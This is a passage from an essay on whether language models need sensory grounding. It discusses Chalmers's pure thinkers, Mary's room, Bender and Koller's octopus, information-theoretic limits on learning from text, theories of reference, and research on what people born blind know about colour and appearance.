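Other doubts concern the method. When people imagine someone working on a proof, they usually picture symbols or hear an inner voice. Without this imagery, it is hard to be sure you are still imagining a thinker and not just repeating the words "it judges that one plus one is two". An opponent can also run the argument in reverse. Suppose it is conceivable, and therefore possible, that all thought necessarily involves the senses. In the standard logic of possibility, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so pure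 thinkers would be impossible. The two arguments can't both be sound, and we can't tell from conceivability alone which one to reject.

Chalmers is well known for a similar argument about "zombies", imaginary beings that are physically identical to us but have no experiences. Murillo-Lara (2023) argues in *Leaving the Dream Behind* that conceivability can't settle the metaphysics of consciousness. The case for pure thinkers is more modest, because Chalmers explicitly allows that other considerations could defeat it and presents it as a challenge to opponents, not a proof. As a challenge it succeeds, since anyone who says that all thought needs senses must now explain why arithmetic does.

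Chalmers imagines his pure thinkers as conscious. They experience thinking and reasoning, but no sights or sounds. Masi (2026), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, raises the possibility that meaning depends on conscious experience, in which case even giving an AI a body might not be enough for meaning. This is no objection to a conscious pure thinker, but it makes the result harder to apply to AI systems, since nobody has established whether they are conscious.

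### What it could think about, with and without language

A pure thinker could do more than arithmetic. It could think "I think, therefore I am", as Descartes did, and have concepts such as cause, law, property and truth. With these it could speculate about the world outside. It might suppose that something causes its thoughts, or that there are three quantities related by a certain law. If it could observe its own thinking, it might even develop a small science to explain the patterns in it.

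Chalmers describes a being that has never had senses as largely a "structuralist" thinker, able to grasp how things are related but not what they are like. He compares it to a person with red-green colour blindness, who can know how red relates to the other colours without having the usual concept of red.

Chalmers then adds language. A "pure thinker/talker" understands and produces sentences, but receives them digitally rather than through eyes or ears. It is a closer match for a language model, although he doesn't claim that language models think.

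| Subject | Pure thinker | With language added |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, logic, its own thoughts | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Arguably, from noticing that thoughts follow one another | The same, plus dates and history |
| Space | Its mathematical structure, but perhaps not how space looks | Much the same |
| Particular people and substances, such as Barack Obama or water | Only by description, such as "whatever causes this thought" | Yes, through other people's use of the words |
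| Red, loud, painful | Structure at most | Partial, relying on speakers who have the experience |
| Walking, riding a bicycle | Some theory | More theory, but not the skill |

The biggest change is in thoughts about particular things. The thinker/talker can start to think about Obama himself by reading that he was president from 2009 and comes from Hawaii. Its thoughts are connected to him through the people who wrote about him, much like the thoughts of anyone who knows him only from newspapers.

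Language also carries a lot of structure. In his slides, Chalmers imagines a huge set of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from 8th Street to City Hall (three stops downtown). A system that learned to predict the answers would develop something like a map without ever having experienced the subway. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, reach a similar view by comparing words to entries in a shared codebook. Text shows how the entries are related, but people's senses supply their content, so a model without sensors has to infer each entry's content from its neighbours.

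Language would also let a thinker discover some of the gaps in its knowledge. A pure thinker has no reason to suspect that there are colours, but a thinker/talker can read that people see them and work out that it doesn't.

It's less clear how much of this applies to real language models. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that on Saul Kripke's original account, a person who learns a name from someone else must intend to use it for the same thing that person does. A thinker/talker can presumably form that intention, since Chalmers stipulates that it thinks. Nobody is sure that a language model can, so some philosophers have dropped the requirement.

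In a 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue instead that for a model's internal state to refer to something, training must have favoured it because it carries information about the world. They think that training a model to give accurate answers can achieve this. A commenter objects that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. That is a fair point about understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that the states refer to something.

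### Mary's room

In the 1980s the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and screens she has learned every physical fact about colour, including how light affects the eye and how the brain responds. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought she learned something new, and concluded that the physical facts can't be all the facts. According to Papineau, an older school of physicalists replied that Mary already had every concept of experience while she was in the room, but most physicalists now concede something to Jackson's side. If she did lack a concept, she had a gap in her experience that she could have told people about.

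Chalmers uses Mary to ask whether seeing colour would improve her performance. It might make some hard questions about colour easier for an ordinary human Mary. But suppose Mary is an ideal reasoner, who can work out everything that follows from what she knows. Inside the room, she can already predict which shades people will confuse and what they will say about a sunset. Chalmers thinks it is "not clear" that seeing red would let her answer any new question, though it might at best let her answer the old ones faster.

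Mary can now look at a door and say what colour it is, but she could have learned that from a phone call to her room or from a light meter. Her sight has closed an informational gap about the door, which any other source of the same fact could have closed. Her experience is needed for questions like "Is this what red looks like?", asked while she looks at something red, and no written exam can include them. So an experiential gap could last forever without lowering Mary's exam score. If that's right, a lasting gap in experience does not by itself show that a system will be limited in what it can do in writing.

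Chalmers makes the same claim about AI. Suppose developers wrote out all of a multimodal model's image data as text and gave it to a text-only model of similar size and design. If both models were powerful enough, he would expect them to do about equally well on text tasks. As partial support, he notes that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image training on exams such as those for law school, and the scores were usually very close. He also cites studies in which text-trained models arranged colours much as multimodal ones did.

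In March 2023 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning argued that they do. Arguing the other side in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguished behaving as if one understands from feeling as if one understands. He thought the models of the time might do the first without the second.

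A picture file and a written-out version of it both reach a model as strings of numbers, and the model processes them in similar ways. This is a puzzle for Chalmers's position, because it would be odd if only the picture file could give a model the full concept of red. He leaves the question open, but leans towards saying that a text-only model that handles written-out pictures well enough is already doing a sort of sensing. If so, even the experiential gap might close without a camera.

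### Ideal reasoners and real ones

Real models are not ideal reasoners, and nobody writes out the contents of every photograph. Xie and Alanwar point out that the word "car" takes up a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand. A caption leaves out nearly everything in the picture. So a model that has only read captions lacks information as well as experience, and Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think the lack of information is harmless.

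Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, measured what pictures add to a model's training. They trained pairs of models at six sizes, giving both models in each pair the same text, including the text that accompanied pictures. One model also received the pictures, while the other received blank filler of the same length. On 15 general text-only tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, average scores were nearly the same with or without pictures, as Chalmers would expect.

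Pictures did help with spatial reasoning. On written problems about following routes, locating objects and stacking blocks, the largest model trained with pictures averaged 44%, against 40% for its partner trained without them. Size helped more, since the smallest models scored about 15% with or without pictures. Even the largest picture-trained model often failed at stacking blocks because it tried to pick up one that had another on top. The result doesn't contradict Chalmers, because the pictures contained layouts that the text left out. Unlike Mary, the model trained without pictures hadn't been given all the relevant information.

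An earlier experiment by the same group is harder to reconcile with his view. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage on written maze and map problems grew with model size, whereas he expects differences to disappear in powerful models that have the same information. The models didn't have the same information here either, because the text-only ones received neither the pictures nor the text that came with them. In the later, better-controlled experiment, the advantage didn't grow steadily with size.

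Training with pictures sometimes seems to hurt other skills. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), small models trained on limited data that included pictures briefly led on grammar tests before text-only models overtook them. The two groups also learned from different text, so the pictures may not explain the result.

Training on text seems to improve a model's ability with images more reliably than training on visual data improves its language. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), models that received the same amount of visual data became better at understanding and generating images the more text they were trained on. Some of that improvement may come simply from training on more data. But *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports the same imbalance, with text improving the models' image generation and visual data making very little difference to their language. Lupyan et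 al. (2026), in *How important is language for human like intelligence*, ask whether human intelligence, too, owes more to language than many cognitive scientists have assumed.

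## An octopus that learns only from messages

Chalmers stipulates that his thinker understands the sentences it receives. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that nothing could learn to understand sentences if sentences were all it ever got. Their best-known illustration involves an octopus.

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit or observe the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies accurately, and it notices which words appear in similar contexts. But it has never seen the things the words stand for, so if someone put a coconut and a mango in front of it, it couldn't pick out the coconut.

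Eventually the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A as if it were B. Small talk goes well because it only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often answered similar-looking messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A is satisfied. Bender and Koller stress that A supplies all the meaning of the reply, because she assumes that a person meant something by the words.

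Finally a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no idea what she means. A would discover the deception, but the bear kills her before she can.

### A claim about meaning and a prediction about performance

Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks or sounds. Meaning is the relation between a form and what a speaker wants to communicate by it, which concerns something outside language. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. These definitions make it hard to avoid their conclusion that such a system can't learn meaning, because its training data contain forms but not what speakers wanted to communicate by them. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) objects that later papers cite this claim about what is possible in principle as if it were a finding about how well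 particular models perform.

However, Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a paper about teaching the debate, takes them to mean that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" When they reworded the question as a story about a survivalist, one answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. GPT-2 also couldn't correctly finish the sentence "Three plus five equals", and its attempts included seven, six, ten and five. Bender and Koller thought this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM" (language model).

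The arithmetic prediction failed almost at once. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few worked examples. Chatbots now do far harder mathematics and give sensible advice about bears.

A defender can answer that post-training and images make today's chatbots more than pure language models, and that Bender and Koller never denied that such extras could teach some meaning. They even conceded that the Java code on a public website contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner could get partial grounding from these if its developers equipped it to interpret them. This is a fair defence of the claim about meaning, but it makes the claim less relevant to the systems people use, and the prediction about three plus five was still wrong.

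The story is persuasive largely because the octopus has so little text to learn from. The two castaways may never have mentioned bears, in which case a human eavesdropper who had never heard of bears wouldn't know how to respond either. A model trained on the web, by contrast, has read survival manuals and accounts of actual attacks. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people keep finding new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But even without understanding, the octopus could learn rules for producing responses instead of memorising them, just as a learner that has picked up the rule for addition doesn't need to store every sum.

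In 2023, Bender moved the thought experiment to the National Library of Thailand, where a reader who knows no Thai has unlimited time but no pictures or translations. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) still maintains that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. That may be true, but it leaves open how much a learner can do with those patterns.

### Photographs without captions

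Bender and Koller also proposed a narrower test. Developers train a model on English text and, separately, on a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Then they show it a photograph and ask how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and unfair to make the point that the training data never connected words to pictures.

*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) examined an assumption behind the photograph test, that what a model learns about words is unrelated to what another model learns about images. Models represent each word or picture as a list of numbers, called a vector, and similar things get similar vectors. The study found that text models and image models arrange their vectors in partly matching ways, and it calls the test misleading. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise reports that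 researchers can map word vectors onto image vectors precisely enough to find the right visual concept from a word's vector.

Fitting a map like this normally takes some words and pictures that are already matched. If you have two street plans of the same city and only one has names, you can line them up once you identify a few landmarks. So text may not contain the link to the visible world, but it can contain enough structure that a small amount of outside information completes the link. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus argument is strongest if causal or informational contact is the only way to represent the world. A matching structure might be another way.

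### How much text can carry

Information theory sets a limit on what any learner can get from text. Let W be some state of the world, T the text that people write about it, and M a model that learns only from T. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. H(W) is the number of bits needed to settle W, and H(W|T) is the number still needed after reading T. The information that T gives about W is the difference:

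I(W;T) = H(W) − H(W|T)

The data processing inequality then states:

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;T)

The model can't hold more information about the world than the text did. The proof is short. Count the information that T and M together give about W in two different orders:

I(W;T) + I(W;M|T) = I(W;M) + I(W;T|M)

The second term is zero because W affects M only through T, so someone who has the text learns nothing more about the world from the model. The last term can't be negative. I(W;M) is therefore at most I(W;T).

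Suppose a sealed tin contains one of 16 equally likely shades of paint. Identifying the shade takes 4 bits, since four yes-or-no answers distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases. The shop's catalogue divides the shades equally into reds, yellows, greens and blues, and lists this tin as a red. Separating the four remaining shades would take 2 more bits, so the catalogue has supplied 4 − 2 = 2 bits. The best possible guess now has a one in four chance of being right, no matter how intelligent the reader is or how long they study the catalogue.

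A second source can supply the other 2 bits. If the manufacturer has a table of the wavelength measured for each tin, and the four reds differ in wavelength, then looking up this tin shows which red it is. The reader doesn't have to see anything, because a wavelength is a number.

Intelligence does help when the text implies more than it states. Suppose the catalogue adds that this tin is darker than its neighbour, and a different page lists that neighbour as the second-lightest red. A careless reader still has 2 bits, but one who combines the two remarks rules out two of the four reds and has 3 bits. No reader can get the fourth bit from the catalogue. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that computation can't create information about something external, but a deeper search or a better representation can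 bring out more of what fixed data already imply.

The same work warns against reading too much into the theorem, which doesn't distinguish between methods that are all still below the ceiling. Showing that a lack of senses is holding a model back requires showing either that the text contains nothing relevant to the question or that the model has already extracted nearly everything in the text. Text often contains a lot that is relevant. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models need supplementing, but it still describes text as a "compressed and indirect record" of people acting on their surroundings.

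*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) turns the inequality into a score by dividing the information the model's input gives about the right answer by the information needed to determine it. For the tin of paint, the original catalogue entry gives a ceiling of 2/4, or one half. The proof separates three losses of information. Some of the relevant context never reaches the model. The model then loses some information when it converts its input into an internal representation, and more when it turns that representation into an answer. A better model reduces only the second and third losses.

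### Where the ceiling is in real language

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, estimated such ceilings for what speakers mean. They split a listener's uncertainty after hearing an utterance into the part that knowing the context would resolve and the part that would still remain.

Cheng and Cotterell's first natural example is Mandarin, in which a speaker can drop the pronoun and ask the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" They took about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which lacked a pronoun, and calculated that no system reading a line alone could name the intended pronoun more than about 93% of the time. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time. Six language models did hardly any better, even though three had also learned from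 images.

The second example used a game in which one player describes one of three colour chips and the other has to click on it. A message such as "darkish red" is enough for someone who can see the three chips. Someone given only the words could place the colour within a set distance of the right one an estimated 70% of the time at best, and all six models fell below that.

These results show a limit, but they are weak evidence that an AI needs a body. Even a person would face the same limit if they read only the subtitle, because the scene on the screen determines the pronoun. A text description of the scene might also be enough. Cheng and Cotterell say future work should examine how much added context helps. They also say that models larger than theirs, which had at most 14 billion weights, might get closer to the limit.

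*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the argument to business records. An analyst at an insurance company condenses a table of losses into a sentence, and no model trained on such sentences can rebuild the table. Giving the model the table along with the question would supply the missing numbers. The paper, which favours a different kind of model built for numbers, argues that a language model would still approach the table with habits it learned from prose. Those habits may well make it worse at the job, but the remaining problem would be one of skill.

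Any camera, search tool or helpful person opens another route from W to M, so the limit set by the original text no longer applies. Even the octopus gets a new route when it cuts the cable and poses as B. Before that, it could learn only from what A and B happened to mention, but now it can ask A how big the bear is and how long the sticks are. It might still not know what a bear is like, but it would have better information for an answer. Laboratory measurements can provide new information in the same way on a larger scale.

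### Living off other people's grounding

Because people wrote T, it reflects some of their contact with the world. Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé compare two routes from a question to an answer in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, the December 2025 paper that describes models as circumventing Harnad's problem. On the human route, someone consults books or websites and works out what they imply about the world. On the other route, someone types a prompt, the model produces text, and a person interprets it. People can also check the world by direct experience, which the model's route never includes.

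Floridi and colleagues count a model's answer as sound if a suitably idealised person could conclude everything in it from reliable content. Asked what photosynthesis needs, a model that answers "light and carbon dioxide" is sound, though it has left out water. If it adds soil, it has hallucinated. Borrowing grounding from human writing works where the writing on a subject is accurate, consistent and plentiful enough for its patterns to match the facts. Elsewhere, they argue, the model has no grounding of its own to fall back on. They list six stages at which things can go wrong, from how software splits text into pieces to how a reader interprets the result.

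Their examples include an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. The correct policy was in the airline's documents, so the chatbot didn't need senses to get it right. Its mistake seems more like that of the careless reader of the paint catalogue, and better models or a link to the right document can reduce such errors.

Floridi and colleagues go further and call hallucinations inevitable, because a system without grounding can't tell a plausible pattern from a true claim. But by their definition, a refusal always counts as sound because it asserts nothing, so a model that declined to answer whenever its sources gave little support would hallucinate less without becoming any more grounded. A person who has never been to France also can't check by looking that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but can still safely say that it is.

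They also deny that cameras, robots or search tools solve the problem. A photograph or a sensor reading reaches the system as encoded data, so they count it as more content rather than experience. They admit that it is still disputed whether a future machine's contact with the world could be rich enough to count as experience. The distinction may matter to what a machine means by "red", but the wavelength supplies the missing information about the tin of paint whether it is classed as content or experience.

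### Whether borrowed reference is enough

Some philosophers think everyone refers to things by what Floridi and colleagues call circumventing. Chalmers relies on this idea when he says his thinker can refer to Obama through other people's words. Mandelkern and Linzen apply it to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023).

They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a student called Luke, who has just read Peano's name in a one-line article, texts you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has made a false claim about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke has never met Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is wrong. His word still refers to Peano because it comes from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man.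 In the same way, most people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms.

A language model's training text has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that Bender and Koller's premise that the model receives only form is misleading, because people have already used these forms to refer to things. They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer, since that depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, which they leave open. They also note that Bender and Koller asked a slightly different question, whether a model can learn the relation between words and the world. A word can stand in that relation even if its user hasn't learned it.

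Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give the most thorough reply in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They keep Kripke's requirement that someone who borrows a name intend to use it as others do, and deny that language models can meet it. They also argue that belonging to a community doesn't settle what an ambiguous sentence means. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, only the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated part of this reply. They answer that the required intention must be very slight, since small children have it, and that nobody has shown that models can't have it.

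Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that names pose a further problem, because millions of people are called Muhammad but a model has a single vector for the name. A message telling one of them his credit score might therefore refer to a famous boxer. But as Rhee (2026) points out in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, a model recomputes its internal states from the surrounding words, which is how it distinguishes Paris, France from Paris, Texas. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, inherited from human practice through language.

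*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises another reply to the octopus argument, one that makes reference less important. On this view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and text is full of those relations. Words such as "justice" and "quark" don't connect directly to anything people perceive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of relations fits too many things to settle what a word means. The rule for "and", for example, also describes an electrical circuit that switches on only when both inputs are on. In a 2022 survey, about half of researchers in the field agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

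This dispute has limited bearing on what an AI can do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the outputs meaningless, but they accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. Mandelkern and Linzen's own example shows that someone can refer to a person and still have false beliefs about him. Luke succeeds in talking about Peano but is wrong about what Peano proved, and he would need to read another article to correct the mistake.

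## What people born blind know about appearance

The octopus and the floating man are imaginary, but people born blind really do have to learn about colour from what others tell them. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat it while believing that "yellow" meant how a marigold feels.

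People born blind know more about colour than Locke expected. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old called Kelli, who knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can detect it only with their eyes. She could also say that milk is white and grass is green. Blind adults know that orange is closer to red than to blue. They are much less reliable about the colours of particular animals, and their mistakes give some idea of how they learn about things they can't see.

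### Elephants, bears and cows

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people of similar age and education what animals look like. Few people get the chance to learn an elephant's shape by touch, though anyone could in principle. The blind participants read the animals' names in Braille and the sighted ones in print. Everyone put 13 animals in order of size and 15 in order of height. They then sorted 30 animals into piles three times, once each by shape, skin texture and colour.

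On average, the two groups produced nearly the same orders. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, and both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows. But only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as bigger than cows and giraffes as taller than elephants. Individual blind participants also matched the order given by a separate sighted group tested online less closely. They put 50% of the animals in the same position by size, compared with 81% for the sighted participants, and 30% by height, compared with 62%.

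To compare the piles, the researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals together. They then measured how well the groups' figures matched, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Property | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with rest of sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
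| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The difference between individuals on shape was small enough to be chance, but the differences on texture and colour were not. When sorting by colour, sighted participants put polar bears with sheep and swans, and flamingos with pigs. The blind participants' piles had no shared groups of this kind.

### Remembering descriptions or working it out

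The blind participants may have remembered what they did know from descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", or they may have inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird and that birds have feathers can work out that a robin has feathers without ever hearing one described.

If people relied mainly on remembered descriptions, blind and sighted people should disagree most about whatever is hardest to describe. To find out what that was, Kim and her co-authors asked the sighted participants to label their piles and measured how consistent the labels were:

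D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the total number of words people used for an animal and nᵢ is the number of times they used a particular word. D is the chance that two of those words, picked at random, are the same. If people used ten words for an animal, and seven were "grey" and the other three all differed, D would be (7 × 6) / (10 × 9), or about 0.47. The average D was 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. So colour was the easiest property to describe, yet the two groups disagreed about it most.

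The blind participants' mistakes also suggest that they inferred what animals look like. In a separate task, participants chose whether each animal had scales, feathers, skin or fur. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 45% said the same of rhinos, while more than 95% of the sighted participants chose skin for both. It's unlikely that anyone had told the blind participants that hippos are furry, but it's a sensible guess for someone who knows that hippos are mammals and that most land mammals have fur. Blind participants rarely confused broader categories such as mammals and birds, and 90% correctly said that pigeons have feathers.

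Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish usually do, while three-quarters of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too fine to see easily.

In another task, participants had to say which of three animals differed most in shape from the other two. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65% of the sighted participants picked the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and long legs. Of the blind participants, 63% picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

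Inference works badly for colour because an animal's colour depends very little on what kind of animal it is. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white, and knowing that something is a bear doesn't imply that it is white.

The evidence is more convincing on fur than on colour. Kim and colleagues measured only how consistently people described colours when asked, and people may rarely mention a property that is easy to describe. They acknowledge that people may talk about animal colours less, but knew of no evidence for it. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, cite later work showing that animals' typical colours are surprisingly difficult to extract from what sighted people say. They also suggest that blind people may take less interest in animal colours because little depends on them, whereas you can tell from a banana's colour whether it's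 ripe.

The blind participants may also have known less about animals in general. The two groups sorted animals similarly by habitat but differed on diet, which isn't a matter of appearance. A gap in general knowledge could also explain some of the disagreement about texture or size.

### Colours that have a reason

Blind people do much better when there is a reason for an object's colour. In *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, Barratt (2021) reports that Kim and other colleagues later tested 20 blind and 19 sighted people. Both groups understood that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. Participants might have remembered this, so the researchers also asked about made-up objects from a remote island, a test that Rosen describes in *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*. The two groups again gave similar answers.

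Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, many colours served a purpose for only one object, such as a fairy tale book but not an instruction manual, or fruit sweets but not painkillers. Both groups estimated more colours for that object, by about the same margin.

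A separate group of sighted people rated how much many colours would help each object do its job. Their ratings correlated about as strongly with the blind group's estimates (0.82) as with the sighted group's (0.84). When the researchers asked for reasons, one sighted participant mentioned the colourful fairy tale books at home. A blind participant said that fairy tale books are for children and that colours get a child's attention.

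Blind people still rely on memory for facts about appearance that nobody could work out. Most know that American school buses are yellow, for example, because somebody has told them.

### Knowing a colour and using it

People can know a fact and still not use it unless someone asks. In a 2007 study by Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill, all but a few of the blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables, as Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) report in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*. Blind and sighted participants also judged how similar everyday objects were in sets of three, without being told to consider colour. Colour influenced the sighted participants' judgements of fruit and vegetables but not the blind participants', even when the blind participants could name the colours correctly.

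*The role of action representations in thematic object relations* notes that neither people born blind nor sighted people used colour when comparing household items. So sighted people use colour only where they have found it informative.

Ignoring colour in this task wasn't a mistake, since a lemon isn't objectively more like a banana than like a lime. Blind and sighted people disagree particularly widely about which birds are similar. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* notes that sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on how animals look, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on how animals behave and where they live. Blind people's way of grouping birds may therefore be no worse than sighted people's.

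Failing to use a fact does matter when the task depends on it and nobody mentions it. Someone might know that green bananas are unripe but not think to ask about colour when ordering fruit for tonight's pudding. Similarly, an AI might correctly answer that wet marble is slippery, then plan a route across a freshly mopped marble lobby for someone on crutches. A test of direct questions wouldn't reveal this problem. Chalmers's ideal version of Mary avoids it by definition.

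### What touch can replace

Blind people can learn much of what sighted people usually learn by looking. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties such as size and shape "remappable", because people can also learn them through another sense. Even words for visual events may relate to touch or effort. Ostarek and Bottini point out that things that glimmer are usually smooth, and that staring takes muscular effort. Colour has no such substitute, so they consider it the best test of whether a concept requires experience.

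To find out whether touch makes up for missing sight, Speed and her co-authors compared 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind from birth or early childhood with 17 sighted ones. For each of 100 nouns, participants rated from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience the object through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body. The blind participants' ratings for touch averaged 3.35, compared with 2.74 for the sighted. The blind group rated touch higher for food, musical instruments, fabrics and strong-smelling things, but not for animals, which included some that few people in either group will have handled, such as an alligator and a wasp. Researchers have given language models similar rating tasks.

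The two groups' ratings for vision did not differ significantly, at 4.09 for the blind participants and 4.36 for the sighted. The question was about how people in general experience the objects, so a blind person could answer it by knowing that sighted people recognise a peacock by looking at it. The result shows that the blind participants understood the role of sight in other people's lives, but not that they had a visual concept of a peacock themselves.

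Gestures can bring out knowledge that is hard to put into words. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to convey each of about 60 words without speaking. The two groups were equally likely to gesture for things people handle, such as spoons, because they could act out using them. The blind participants produced fewer gestures for animals and for large objects such as bridges. They were also less likely to trace an object's outline in the air or to imitate an animal with their own bodies.

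A missing gesture doesn't prove missing knowledge, because someone who has never watched another person draw in the air might know the shape of a bridge but not how to show it. But the participants also listed the features of each thing in words. The two groups' lists overlapped a lot but differed in the finer details, particularly for animals.

Blind people seem to learn from language some of what sighted people learn about colour by seeing it. When some blind people judge which colours are similar, their answers form the same colour wheel as sighted people's. Ostarek and Bottini describe two brain-imaging studies in which researchers looked for activity corresponding to these similarities. They found it in an area that processes colour in sighted people, but in areas associated with language or abstract knowledge in blind people. Imaging can't prove that any of these areas is responsible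 for the judgements, but the findings are what you would expect if blind people were using a workaround that gave them the same answers without experiencing colour.

### Knowing that something is missing

People born blind know that they can't see and that other people can, so they can ask someone when they need to know the colour of a shirt. Most of the gaps that blindness leaves in their factual knowledge are easy to close this way. A friend can tell them in one sentence that polar bears are white. The sentence won't give them the experience of seeing white, but they don't need that experience to group polar bears with other white animals.

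People born blind could still be unaware of particular mistakes, since a person who is certain that hippos have fur has no reason to ask about it. The texture task can't show how many participants were certain, because they had to choose one of the four coverings, with no option to answer "I don't know". The blind participants rated the animals as less familiar than the sighted participants did, at 2.6 against 3.3 on a four-point scale. This may mean that they were aware of knowing less, or only that they had a stricter idea of what "familiar" means.

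### How far the comparison applies to AI

A language model trained only on text lacks much more than sight. A blind person can feel a dog's back and use what they learn to understand a description of a wolf. They have also spent a lifetime moving around, handling things and talking to people who can correct them. Their success with shape is therefore weak evidence of how well a system without touch would do. Colour is a fairer comparison because touch doesn't help with it, but a blind person can still compare colour with other experiences.

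A language model has far more text to learn from than a blind person does, and a much better memory for it. It can learn that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink from descriptions that most people, blind or sighted, never encounter. Hauptman and colleagues note that smaller models sometimes get colours wrong, and may label bananas green, for example, because writers mention unusual colours more often than usual ones. Large models do better, but they may not need to infer as much as a blind person does, so it is risky to assume that they learn in the same way.

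Hauptman and her co-authors also gave their colour-counting test to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. Like the people, it estimated more colours for objects whose colours serve a purpose. Its estimates correlated on average at 0.50 with those of individual blind and sighted participants, while the blind participants' estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group. For a few objects, such as scrapbooking tape, its estimates were far from the human ones. These scores can't show whether GPT-4 reasoned about what the objects were for or drew on many remembered descriptions.

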